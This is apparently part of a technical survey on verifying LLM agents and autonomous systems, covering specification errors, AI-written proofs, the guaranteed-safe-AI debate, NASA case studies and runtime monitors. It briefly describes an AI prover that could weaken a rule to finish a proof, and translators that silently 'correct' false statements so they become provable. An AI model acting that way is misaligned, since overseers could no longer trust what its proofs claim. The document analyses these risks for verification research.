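Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in verifying LLM agents. They cite the benchmark *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of 2024 models' translations from ordinary language into a planning language were correct.

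The models had to translate descriptions of simple tasks into the planning domain definition language (PDDL), in which a file lists the starting facts and the goal of a problem. The tasks involved stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Zuo and colleagues turned each file into a graph of objects and facts, added any facts missing from the goal but implied by it, and checked whether the graph had the same structure as the graph of a correct answer. Comparing the text of the files would reject many correct answers, because different files can describe the same problem. Checking only whether a planning program can solve the problem would accept files that describe the wrong problem, as long as it has a solution.

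GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and a solvable problem in 94.4%, but the correct problem in only 24.8%. About 70% of its translations would therefore have passed a solvability check while describing the wrong problem. The best result of any model was 34.2%, from Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the task.

Neither figure shows how well a model in 2026 would translate a rule like S. The models tested are two years old, and the benchmark covers starting facts and goals, not the order of events. Many of the errors also came from declaring types for objects when the definitions the models had received didn't use types. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored this mistake. The finding that will probably last is that output can pass automatic checks and still be incorrect.

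That gap still exists. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects several results from 2026. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in concluding that specifications need expert attention, but other people made the measurements. The table compares two of these results with GPT-4o's. TLA+ is a language for modelling concurrent systems, and Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

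| Task | Automatic check | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Planning problems in PDDL, GPT-4o (2024) | 94.4% solvable | 24.8% described the right problem |
| TLA+ models of real programs, leading language models (2026) | score near 100% for syntax | score of about 46% for matching the program |
| Graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean, one AI agent (2026) | 89.5% compiled | 60.5% faithful to the original |

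In one TLA+ test, researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a database that uses a published algorithm called Raft to keep several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the Raft paper. The model passed every check, but it described the published algorithm rather than Etcd's code.

Language models also sometimes correct a mistake that they should have translated. Tolmach and Klaus describe a system that had to translate the false statement "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement became vacuously true and a prover could prove it. All the specially trained translators in that study made such silent corrections, and those that were best at translating true statements made the most. A language model that translated the payments agent's code could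 similarly leave out the transition that pays after a timeout, because it looks like a mistake. The formal model has to include that transition so that verification can find the mistake.

A review by another language model catches only some translation errors. In a study of specifications for Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Checking the translation against the program is safer. If the translated model is executable, engineers can run it and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. Conventional translation software is more reliable still, because engineers can prove it correct once, or fix a faulty translation rule for every program at the same time.

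### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Proofs are a much better task for language models than specifications, because mistakes in proofs do little harm. A small program called a proof checker examines every step, so nobody has to trust or even read the proof. If the proof is invalid, the checker rejects it and the language model has to try again, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*.

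AI has quickly become better at writing proofs. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that Claude could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human to manage the project. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a payment network accepts can cover its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. Category now thinks AI agents could do more than 95% of that work, but hasn't repeated it to check.

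The largest project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. For comparison, the proof for seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took around 20 person-years.

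The project avoided most of the difficulty of writing rules by reusing existing tests. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. As the Russian news site OpenNET explains in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into formal rules, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, far too many to test. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let some inputs overflow a buffer.

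EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs in a modelled environment of a RISC-V processor and Linux. They don't show that every other program using these libraries is safe, since it might call them in ways that the test programs don't. More importantly, "doesn't crash" is a weak rule. A library that always returned the wrong answer would satisfy it, and so would a payments agent that paid everyone without approval. A stronger rule has to come from another source, such as a published standard. Claude could prove that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows one, but most software has no such standard.

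A few weeks later, Google DeepMind published a proof of a richer specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove several security properties of code from the messaging app Signal, including that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The proof is about 6.5 million lines long and depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of the processor. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications. The code came from a test program for one-to-one messaging and did not include the whole Signal library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

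Chaudhuri and colleagues accept a proof only if it matches the specification that people have approved. Otherwise, an AI agent that is rewarded for finishing proofs and allowed to edit the rules could cheat by weakening a difficult rule instead of fixing the bug. For example, an agent asked to prove that the faulty payments agent satisfies S could succeed by adding "unless the request has timed out" to S.

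Both projects examined compiled machine code instead of source code. This removes the need to trust the compiler or to model each programming language separately, but it still requires an accurate model of the processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors but far more common.

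Bugs can remain in anything a proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the use of fuzzing (testing with random inputs) on a version of zlib that someone had proved correct in Lean. The fuzzing found a security bug, a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime. The proof didn't cover the runtime, which is the supporting code that executes Lean programs.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties of which program have been proved. A person can easily confirm a bug report, but relying on a proof means reviewing its definitions and models, which can be hard even though the proof itself needs no review. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of supposedly verified software by a thousand, far more than the experts who used to scrutinise such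 work can handle.

Unreviewed models are still useful for finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit for building LLM agents, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. A wrong model does little harm here, because a programmer can confirm each suspected bug in the real code. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a session doesn't show the code is now correct.

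For LLM agents, cheaper proofs mainly help verify the ordinary code around the language model. A company could now prove, at a reasonable cost, that the program that withholds the payment tool until it receives an approval works correctly on every input. Engineers would still have to define what counts as an approval and decide whether each approval covers only one payment.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

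It is hardest to show that the model matches the system when an AI acts in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to obtain strong guarantees even then. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model. This is the model checker's condition E(M) ⊆ R, except that M must now include every part of the world that matters for safety.

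Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software testing tool Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one method among several, but argues that the effort of building a world model would be better spent on working out directly what could go wrong and why. Another objection is that even small language models have billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully analyse.

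Other critics cite the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally checked that bugs wouldn't make its landing software fail, but by one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission.

The sharpest disagreement concerns machines that synthesise DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring these machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to demanding a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The critics have a strong case, because one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

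Defenders reply that the critics have attacked the most ambitious version of the idea and that proofs of narrower properties would also be valuable. Some devices could come with proofs that don't require a model of the human body. A proof for a DNA synthesiser could show that it never makes certain known pathogens, one for a computer could show that nobody can log in without the right credentials, and one for an AI chip could show that it stops working outside a given area or after a set time.

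The narrower proofs also protect against less. A list of known pathogens doesn't include new ones, and an expert has to decide which sequences belong on it. The chip's guarantee depends on physical assumptions, such as that nobody can feed it a false location. For the payments agent, a company can prove that no payment command leaves the program without a recorded approval, but to prove that no customer will ever lose money to fraud, it would need a model of everyone who might try to deceive the approver.

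Evidence could settle some of this. If the proof is correct, the AI can break the rule only in an execution that the world model leaves out, so

P(violation) ≤ P(execution outside the model)

Researchers can estimate the right-hand side by comparing the model with what actually happens. If 3,000 independent trials all stay within the model, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the chance of a violation per trial, under the conditions of the trials. This bound could be very useful, but it is a statistical estimate, and showing a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours is as impractical this way as it is by ordinary testing. The critics therefore seem to be right that proofs cannot provide *guarantees* about the physical world.

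A world model still has an advantage over simply testing the agent. When developers replace the agent, much of the evidence for the model can still apply, whereas test results for the old agent may not. However, the new agent might create situations the trials never covered.

Experiments could also show how much useful work an AI can do under provable restrictions. Hatfield-Dodds expects that verified conventional software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some AI systems will remain formally unverified. Experiments can't settle what counts as harm. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, and anyone writing a specification against misinformation would have to decide how to treat such cases.

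The 2026 proofs strengthen the case for verifying narrow properties, since the software in a DNA synthesiser or a login system is the kind of program that AI can now help to verify. But the proofs for the 123 libraries and for Signal's code apply only to code running on a modelled computer. They don't cover a language model's parameters or any physical outcome, and they don't make it easier to show that a world model is accurate.

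## Studies that applied several methods to the same system

Few researchers have used several of these methods on the same system and compared the results. The most careful comparison is an experiment that NASA researchers published in 2004 on Mars rover software. Later studies cover a robot that hands objects to people and a small set of tasks for LLM agents. In an older case, one part of a NASA spacecraft's program went through model checking and another part didn't. None of the four includes synthesis.

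### Four teams and a Mars rover

K9 was an experimental rover at NASA's Ames Research Center, and a program called the Rover Executive carried out its plans. A plan might require the rover to start a second drive within 10 seconds of finishing the first. A temporal logic with time limits can express this requirement as □(end(drive1) → ◇≤10 start(drive2)).

The Executive consists of several *threads*, parts of a program that run at the same time and share data. Threads can cause defects that appear only when their steps happen in a particular order, such as a *deadlock*, in which threads wait for each other forever, or a *data race*, in which two threads use the same variable at once and at least one changes it.

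Brat, Drusinsky and colleagues (2004), in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, gave four teams of two people the job of finding defects in this program. Each team used one method:

- **Testing:** The team wrote plans, ran the program on them and examined the output.
- **Runtime analysis:** The team had two tools. DBRover is a monitor for temporal logic. JPaX looks for possible deadlocks and data races.
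- **Model checking:** The team used Java PathFinder, the checker that AJPF extends.
- **Static analysis:** The team used PolySpace, which examines code without running it.

Unlike an ordinary monitor, JPaX can detect potential problems that didn't occur in the run it observed. For example, if one thread takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A, JPaX warns that the two could block each other, even if they didn't in that run.

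The participants were four NASA computer scientists and four graduate students on internships. The researchers assigned people to the methods they knew best and gave everyone three days of training. Both members of the model checking team researched the technique, and one had helped to develop Java PathFinder, so ordinary programmers would probably have got less out of model checking.

The researchers put back into the code 12 defects that the developers had fixed, so that they would know what there was to find. They used one as a training example, and another ended up in code that could never run. The remaining ten were four deadlocks, one data race and five defects in how the program carried out plans. The researchers then made three versions of the program, each with seven known defects, to imitate normal development. Each team had 16 hours per version.

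This choice of defects should have favoured testing, since developers usually find defects by ordinary means in the first place. Testing still did worst. Brat and colleagues describe three of the deadlocks individually, and the results for these and the other types of defect were as follows:

| Defect | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | found early | found early | found early |
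| Subtler deadlock | missed | found | found |
| Most complex deadlock | missed | missed | found |
| Data race | missed | found in all three versions | found only in the last version |
| Five plan defects | missed at least two | found the most | found more than testing |

The results for deadlocks and data races follow from how the methods work. A tester who simply runs the program has little control over the order in which threads run, whereas a model checker tries every order. The runtime analysis team missed the most complex deadlock because JPaX detects deadlocks caused by locks, and this one was caused by a thread waiting for a signal.

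The plan defects are weaker evidence about the methods. The runtime analysis team did best at finding them, but it found many the same way the testers did, by printing the rover's actions and comparing them with the plan. It seldom used DBRover, because writing formulas for each plan took longer than reading the output. One member also studied the code until they knew it about as well as its developer, and found defects by reading it.

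The two defects that the testers certainly missed both involved malformed plans. The testers had set out to try such plans but didn't do so systematically, so a more methodical tester might have found both. The model checking team searched exhaustively, using a "universal planner" as its model of the environment. The planner was supposed to generate every plan up to a certain size, but a mistake in it left some out. This hid one defect until the team repaired the planner while working on the last version.

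### Time, false alarms and unexpected defects

Model checking took the most preparation. At first, the checker let every time check come out either way, so a deadline could pass or not pass at any moment. It reported a violation immediately, and the team spent hours working out that the reported execution was impossible. The program did contain the defect, but a different execution exposed it. The team then switched to a simpler clock that moved forward in random steps up to a limit. This reduced the false alarms but could have hidden real defects.

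The model checking team's false alarms decreased with each version, and so did its preparation time, because it could reuse its earlier work. From the second version on, the team ran the checker almost constantly because the search was slow on the 7,300-line program. The testers reported two false alarms and the runtime analysis team reported one, all because they had misunderstood how the Executive should behave. JPaX itself raised no false alarms.

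The testers spent little time finding out why the program had failed, which left much of that work to the organisers. A model checker's counterexample makes the cause easier to find, provided the execution it shows is possible in the real program.

The teams also found 18 defects that nobody had planted, 3 of them deadlocks and 15 plan defects. The methods ranked in nearly the reverse order here from how they ranked on the planted defects. Testing and runtime analysis each found many, while model checking found only two, both of which another team also found. The testers found two of the new deadlocks in the last version by changing the threads' priorities and adding pauses.

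Brat and colleagues left the 18 out of their comparison because they couldn't always tell whether two reports described the same defect. This was reasonable, but it greatly affects the ranking. Model checking did well on defects that the organisers knew about and had made sure the tools could find, but poorly on unexpected defects, which developers most want to find.

Static analysis isn't in the ranking either. PolySpace couldn't read Java, so its team worked on a C version of the program. The planted defects were of kinds that PolySpace doesn't look for, so the researchers planted others for that team. The tool marked so many operations as possibly faulty that the team overlooked some obvious errors and reported many false ones. An analysis usually took about eight hours and once took 23. The team did find four unplanted errors of a kind PolySpace doesn't normally catch, because checking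 its warnings made them read the code carefully.

The experiment's main limitation is its small number of participants. Two people worked together on each method, so there was only one result per method, and nobody can separate the effect of the tool from that of the people. A different pair of testers might have tried malformed plans on the first day. Brat and colleagues say they can't draw statistically valid conclusions. Even this small experiment took about one person-year to prepare, carry out and interpret, which may explain why so few others exist.

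### A deadlock on a spacecraft

In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft. It made its own plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults. About 20 hours later, it failed to switch off the engine as planned. Two threads in the Executive, the part that carried out plans, had deadlocked.

A group at NASA had used model checking on other code in the same Executive two years earlier. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that they spent about 12 person-weeks turning some 3,000 lines of the program into a 500-line model for SPIN. Checking the model then took about a week. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds, so nearly all of the effort was human work.

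The study checked two rules. The first required every task to release its locks before finishing. The second required the program to stop a task if a condition it depended on, such as a camera being on, no longer held. The checks led to the discovery of five errors. One broke the first rule, three broke the second, and one was only an inefficiency that made some code run twice. According to the developers, testing would probably not have found the serious ones.

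One of the five had the same form as the later failure in space:

1. A thread checks a counter to see whether any new events have arrived. None have, so it decides to go to sleep until one does.
2. Before it falls asleep, another thread signals an event and the counter goes up.
3. The first thread goes to sleep anyway and misses the event.

In space, the thread that had sent the signal then waited for a response from the sleeping thread, so neither could continue. The fix is to make checking and going to sleep a single step that other threads can't interrupt.

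Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that tests of Remote Agent uncovered more than 800 bugs in six months, though Havelund and colleagues put the number at 100 to 200 in 18 months. By either count, testing found far more defects than model checking did. But the deadlock never appeared in over 300 hours of system-level tests, even though the threads had passed through the point where it could occur thousands of times on various ground machines.

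By the rule of three, those 300 hours show with 95% confidence only that the deadlock happens less than about once per 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of seeing it in the first 20 hours of flight would be about 18%. The calculation also assumes that conditions in the tests and the flight were alike, but thread timing can change with the machine and with whatever else is running on it.

After the failure, Havelund and colleagues spent a weekend trying to find the deadlock without being told where it was. Some read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others built a small model from those lines, and by Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock. Writing the model took about two hours once they knew which few lines to concentrate on. Members of both groups had recognised the pattern from 1997, which partly explains their success.

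Programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 study had ended, and nobody checked it before the flight, so model checking did not miss the defect. It might not have prevented the failure either, because the study was meant to try out the method and the group didn't have the resources to check the whole program. The case shows that a model checker can find this kind of error and that the error can matter in practice. Searching the new code for the known pattern might also have found it, with very little effort.

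Defects found late can also go unfixed. As the flight approached, a board reviewed each proposed change to Remote Agent, since a fix could introduce new errors and there was little time to test it. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. Engineers wrote a fix for the deadlock while the spacecraft was in flight, but mission managers chose not to send it because it had not been tested enough. Remote Agent completed its remaining goals a few days later with the defect still present.

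### A robot that hands over objects

The robot BERT 2 picks up part of a table and holds it out to a person. It lets go only if its sensors report that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, estimated how often this handover succeeds, using the probabilistic model checker PRISM, a simulator, and an experiment in which ten volunteers each tried ten handovers. They set a target success rate of 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

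The three methods disagreed at first, and the researchers investigated each disagreement:

| Step | Success rate | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model in PRISM | over 99.99% | The robot never dropped anything, and the sensor error rates were guesses |
| First simulation, 100 handovers | 80% | The robot dropped objects far too often |
| Volunteers, 100 handovers | 88% | (the standard for the other two) |
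| Simulation after adjustment, 500 handovers | 87.8% | |
| Model with measured sensor error rates | over 99.99% | The robot could repeat a failed reading until it succeeded |
| Model with one reading per sensor | 90.0% | The robot still never dropped anything |
| Final model | 88.0% | |

The comparison exposed errors that no single method would have revealed. Someone using only the first model would have approved the robot for factory work, which it isn't reliable enough to do. Watching the simulator suggested that the robot might drop the object. Replacing the guessed sensor error rates with measured ones barely changed the model's result. The researchers had measured how often a sensor spoiled a whole handover, but the model applied that rate to each reading.

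The close agreement at the end is much weaker evidence than it looks, however. The researchers had adjusted the simulator until its individual failure rates roughly matched those they had seen with the volunteers. They had put the volunteers' failure rates into the model as well, and its final answer is essentially their product:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The factors are the chances that the pressure sensor works, that the location sensor works, that the robot keeps its grip and that its software doesn't crash. The first three come from the volunteers' 100 handovers, so the result had to be close to 88%. The agreement confirms that the model combines the failures correctly, but it isn't independent evidence of the success rate. With only 100 handovers, the true rate for these conditions could be between about 80% and 94%.

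The crash in that calculation happened once in 500 simulated handovers. The program that plans the robot's movements failed to respond in time, and the control code had no instructions for that case. If the real robot crashes equally often, a test of 100 handovers would have only about an 18% chance of revealing the problem. The crash might never happen on the real robot, since the simulation itself put a heavy load on the computer.

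Webster and colleagues checked seven other requirements without trying to make the methods agree. For some of them, one method had nothing to say:

- **Don't let go if the person isn't ready.** The volunteers were always ready, so the experiments never tested this. The simulator tested it 53 times without a failure, and PRISM proved it for the model.
- **Move slowly within 10 centimetres of a person.** The simulated person never came that close. In the experiments, the robot obeyed this rule in all 90 handovers that the researchers could judge. The model didn't include distances or speeds.
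- **Start at a restricted speed.** The robot broke this rule in 20 of 98 experiments and 63 of 500 simulations. Again, the model couldn't represent it.

Another difference came from a mistake in how the simulator checked a rule. The robot must hand over the object if the person is ready. In the experiments, it failed to do so 10 times out of 98, but in the simulations it passed all 446 times. The simulator's check counted the person as ready only if the sensors detected it, so it ignored every sensor error. The monitor that counts any reply from the approver as an approval has a similar flaw. The researchers noticed the mistake only because they had a second method to compare with.

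The methods differed greatly in the time and resources they required. The final model had 15,623 states, and PRISM built it and computed the success rate in less than a minute. The 500 simulations took 69 seconds each, or nearly ten hours in total on one computer. The experiments required volunteers, a laboratory and the approval of an ethics committee.

### Fifteen scenarios for an LLM agent

*AgentVerify* (2026) is one of the few papers to compare several ways of verifying an LLM agent on the same tasks. Its authors wrote 15 scenarios in which an agent breaks a rule, for example by deleting a file and sending an email without the required approval. The agent used GPT-4-turbo and had 15 tools. Six methods then judged recordings of what it did. The paper gives its results as percentages, but with so few scenarios it is clearer to count them:

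| Method | Scenarios judged correctly, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Checking the complete recording against LTL rules | 13 |
| Checking conditions before and after each action | 12 |
| A monitor with hand-written rules and no temporal logic | 7 |
| Checking four parts of the agent separately and combining the results | 4 |
| A small language model trained to recognise violations | 2 on average |
| A runtime monitor with LTL rules | 1 |

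The top two methods differ by one scenario, which could easily be chance. A score of 13 out of 15 has a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 98%. Many of the scenarios involve a single forbidden action, so checking each action by itself works well on them. This approach would do worse on rules about the order of actions, such as S.

All six methods checked only recorded executions, not what else the agent might have done, although the paper describes its approach as model checking. The study therefore can't show whether model checking finds more than testing or monitoring does.

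Surprisingly, the paper's own runtime monitor came last. The paper attributes this to time limits in the monitor's rules, because many violations stretched over more steps than the limits allowed. The monitor also used only 14 of the 23 rules available to the method that came first. But it did almost as badly on the easy scenarios, where the violation takes a single step, so the time limits can't be the whole explanation.

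A monitor for a safety rule can do as well as an analysis of the complete recording. The three-state monitor for S tracks an open request for any number of steps, and it gives the same verdict on a payment as a later check of the full log. The low score comes from the design of this particular monitor.

Some of the paper's figures can't be right as printed. One repetition of the trained model's test has an accuracy of 4.00%, which would be 0.6 of a scenario. The results for easy and hard scenarios don't correspond to whole numbers of scenarios either. The paper recommends using the runtime monitor together with the analysis of complete recordings, but reports no result for that combination. The comparison is best treated as a rough pilot study.

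### Other comparisons

The NASA studies are more than 20 years old, and their figures for effort and speed are out of date. Computers are far faster, and AI agents can now write a first version of a model that took Havelund and colleagues 12 person-weeks. The reasons why each method missed particular defects have changed much less. A test still covers only the order of events that occurs during that run, and a model checker still misses defects that depend on details left out of the model.

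Newer comparisons mostly cover systems other than LLM agents. *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (Nejati, Briand and Gaaloul, 2019) applied both methods to industrial models written in Simulink, a language for designing control systems. It concluded that the methods complement each other and that engineers gain a good deal by combining them.

The quality of the model can matter more than the choice of method. *Specula* (2026) describes an AI system that writes TLA+ models of existing programs, compares them with the code and corrects them. The paper compares this system with two simpler AI agents, one of which had the standard TLA+ tools. Specula found 62 bugs, the agent with the tools found 3 and the other found 2. The simpler agents' models left out details of the programs, so they reported violations that could never happen in the real code.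 The programs in this study weren't agents, but incomplete models of agents would cause the same problem.

This kind of comparison also avoids the main weakness of the rover experiment. An AI agent can take the place of a human team, so researchers can give the same agent different tools and repeat the experiment as often as they can afford. Nobody appears to have compared testing, model checking and monitoring in this way on a single LLM agent yet.

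Some studies of LLM agents contain smaller comparisons. For example, Xavier and colleagues analysed the workflow and found a defect that ten random executions missed. Kekatos and colleagues ran both their own monitor for time rules and MonPoly on recordings of their medical evacuation agent. Both reported violations at the same six of 32 points. This agreement is good evidence that they programmed their monitor correctly, but not that the events and rules it read were right.

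None of these comparisons includes synthesis. The closest is an experiment by Widmaier, Smidts and Huang (2000), which Brat and colleagues summarise. One team wrote a formal specification for a system that reads security badges and used a tool called Specware to derive the program from it. Another team developed the same system by a conventional process. Both teams received requirements containing two deliberate errors. The Specware team found both errors, while the conventional team found neither. In later tests, the Specware team's program worked correctly in 77% of cases and the conventional team's in 56%.

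The Specware team found two errors in the requirements but didn't correct them. If it had, its program would have worked in 98% of cases, so almost all of the failures came from those errors, which the tool had carried over into the program. The comparison had only one team on each side, the same weakness as in the rover experiment. Specware also needs far more human guidance than the synthesis tools that solve games.

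*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, covers 264 contributions to research on testing LLM agents, 242 of which include a direct evaluation. It still concludes that the decision to accept an agent depends on judges that make mistakes, on a sample of conditions, and on whether the finished system matches the checked specification. More evaluations of single methods won't show which defects one method finds and another misses. To learn that, researchers would have to apply several methods to the same agent with the same known defects, as NASA did with its rover, but with more than one team using each method.

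## Using the methods together over an agent's life

In the rover experiment, researchers kept the teams apart to compare them. Engineers who want a dependable agent can instead connect the methods, using the output of one as the input of another.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A model checker's result depends on assumptions about the environment, and a monitor can check those assumptions while the agent works. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* by Louise Dennis illustrates this combination with a car's cruise control programmed as a BDI agent. The agent receives four true-or-false facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Without assumptions, the checker has to try all 16 combinations each time the car acts.

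Dennis and colleagues assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. This rules out 6 of the 16 combinations. They then checked that once the car has believed it is safe, from then on it always eventually believes that it is safe or that it is braking. The assumptions cut the search from 4,906 states to 1,677 and the time from about 32 minutes to about 8.

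Software turns a single formal description of how the environment behaves into both a simulated environment for the model checker and a monitor for the real environment, so the proof and the monitor use the same assumptions.

To test this, the researchers removed a feature that overrode drivers who accelerated when it was unsafe. The altered program no longer satisfied the rule in an unrestricted environment, but still did under the assumptions. They then ran it in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, and the monitor reported that an assumption had failed.

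Such an alarm means that the proof no longer applies, although the car may not have broken any rule yet. For a safety rule, the alarm comes no later than the first violation, because until an assumption fails, everything that has happened is also possible in the model, where the rule holds. This is true only if the monitor receives correct events and the agent is the same program that was model checked. Engineers still have to decide what happens after an alarm. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* describes a vehicle that makes a safe stop if another vehicle comes closer than the model allowed.

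For the payments agent, rule L depends on the assumption that every wait ends. That assumption is a liveness rule, so the company has to add a deadline, such as 20 steps, which a monitor can check with a counter. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar counter, called a "watchdog", which its monitor increases whenever its verdict on a rule is inconclusive.

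### Generating tests from a model or a strategy

A model can supply tests that random sampling would rarely produce. If an engineer asks a model checker to prove that the payments agent never reaches TimedOut, the proof fails and the checker returns the counterexample *request, timeout*. The engineer turns this into a test script that sends a request to which the approver never responds. The same process can produce a test for every transition in the model. These tests can still reveal behaviour that the model lacks, but a model in which the bank always replies will never produce a test with a lost reply.

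To test a robot, the tester may have to arrange its surroundings. In the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for self-driving cars, the organisers placed barriers and parked cars so that a vehicle had to reverse and pull in repeatedly before it could park. Badithela and Murray (2021), in *Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems*, compute such arrangements automatically. Their algorithm takes a graph of the agent's possible moves, a goal and a list of places the agent should visit on the way. It blocks moves until every route to the goal passes through those places in order. Of the arrangements that do this, it chooses one that leaves as many separate routes as possible, so that the agent still has decisions to make.

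In one small grid, blocking four moves was enough to force the required order. In some layouts, no fixed obstacles can do this, and the surroundings would have to react to the agent during the test.

A synthesised strategy can also be used to generate tests for the controller that carries it out. In *Model-Based Policy Synthesis and Test-Case Generation for Autonomous Systems*, Gu and Enoiu first synthesise a strategy that completes a vehicle's mission however long each action takes. The strategy sets where the vehicle goes next, but not how fast it drives or how it takes a corner. Their tool fills in these details by using reinforcement learning to find reference paths and a model checker to confirm that they follow the strategy. The test cases are points along these paths, which the tool feeds to the steering controller. A test fails if the vehicle strays further from the path than the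 allowed margin and doesn't return in time.

The margin connects the proof to the tests. If the reference path is safe even for a vehicle that strays up to half a metre from it, and the vehicle never strays further, then the actual journey is safe. Gu and Enoiu test the second condition because proving it is extremely difficult when a vehicle's motion follows nonlinear equations. The guarantee for the whole vehicle is therefore limited by how well the tests sample its possible paths.

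Many of these tests take place in simulators, which may differ from the real world, but even simple simulators can be useful. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* cites a study of 33 bugs from a robot's field tests, in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one.

### Monitors as test checks

A monitor can provide the automatic check that a large test campaign needs. Unlike the language model that judged the payments agent's tests in the earlier example, the three-state monitor for S would raise no false alarms, as long as it received correct events.

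*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) combines a monitor with an attack driver, a program that sends the agent hostile inputs. The monitor checks a sequence of messages and tool calls against rules from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Each message or call is labelled with the kinds of personal data involved and the purpose. The monitor needs the sequence because an agent's permission to share a customer's address, for example, can depend on consent given much earlier. The authors applied the method to four case studies with tools taken from published agents. The monitor applies the rules exactly, but its verdicts can be wrong if messages written in ordinary language are labelled incorrectly.

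*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tests a much cruder check on τ²-bench. An agent passes if it changed the database when the task called for a change, or left it unchanged when the task didn't. With the payments agent, the check would catch a payment after a timeout but miss a payment of the wrong amount or a second payment for the same request. The paper uses the check as a minimum standard for more elaborate mechanisms.

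If the company keeps the same monitor after release, it can compare real use with the test results. If the faulty payments agent handles 1,000 requests a day, the test results imply about one unapproved payment a day. Five or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in nine months, so the company should then look for a difference between the tests and current conditions.

### Learning a model during operation

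Probabilistic model checking requires transition probabilities, which developers of LLM agents seldom know in advance. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning them while the agent works. A developer lists the agent's possible states and actions and adds code that records each transition. AgentGuard counts how often each action leads to each state, builds a Markov decision process from the counts, and regularly passes it to the probabilistic model checker Storm. It shows the resulting probabilities and expected costs on a dashboard and raises an alarm if one crosses a threshold.

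Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, an LLM agent that fixes software bugs using 14 tools. The checker can estimate the agent's chance of success, how many more steps it will need and the chance that it will never write a fix. A very high expected number of steps would suggest that the agent is stuck in a loop. The paper reports no measurements, so the example doesn't show how well the method works.

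The learnt model can be badly wrong about rare events. In its first 1,000 requests, the payments agent will see about ten timeouts, and there is a 35% chance that it correctly rejects all ten. The model would then contain no payment after a timeout, and Storm would calculate a zero probability of an unapproved payment. ProbGuard reduces this problem by giving plausible unseen transitions a small probability, but it learns its model before release and doesn't update it afterwards.

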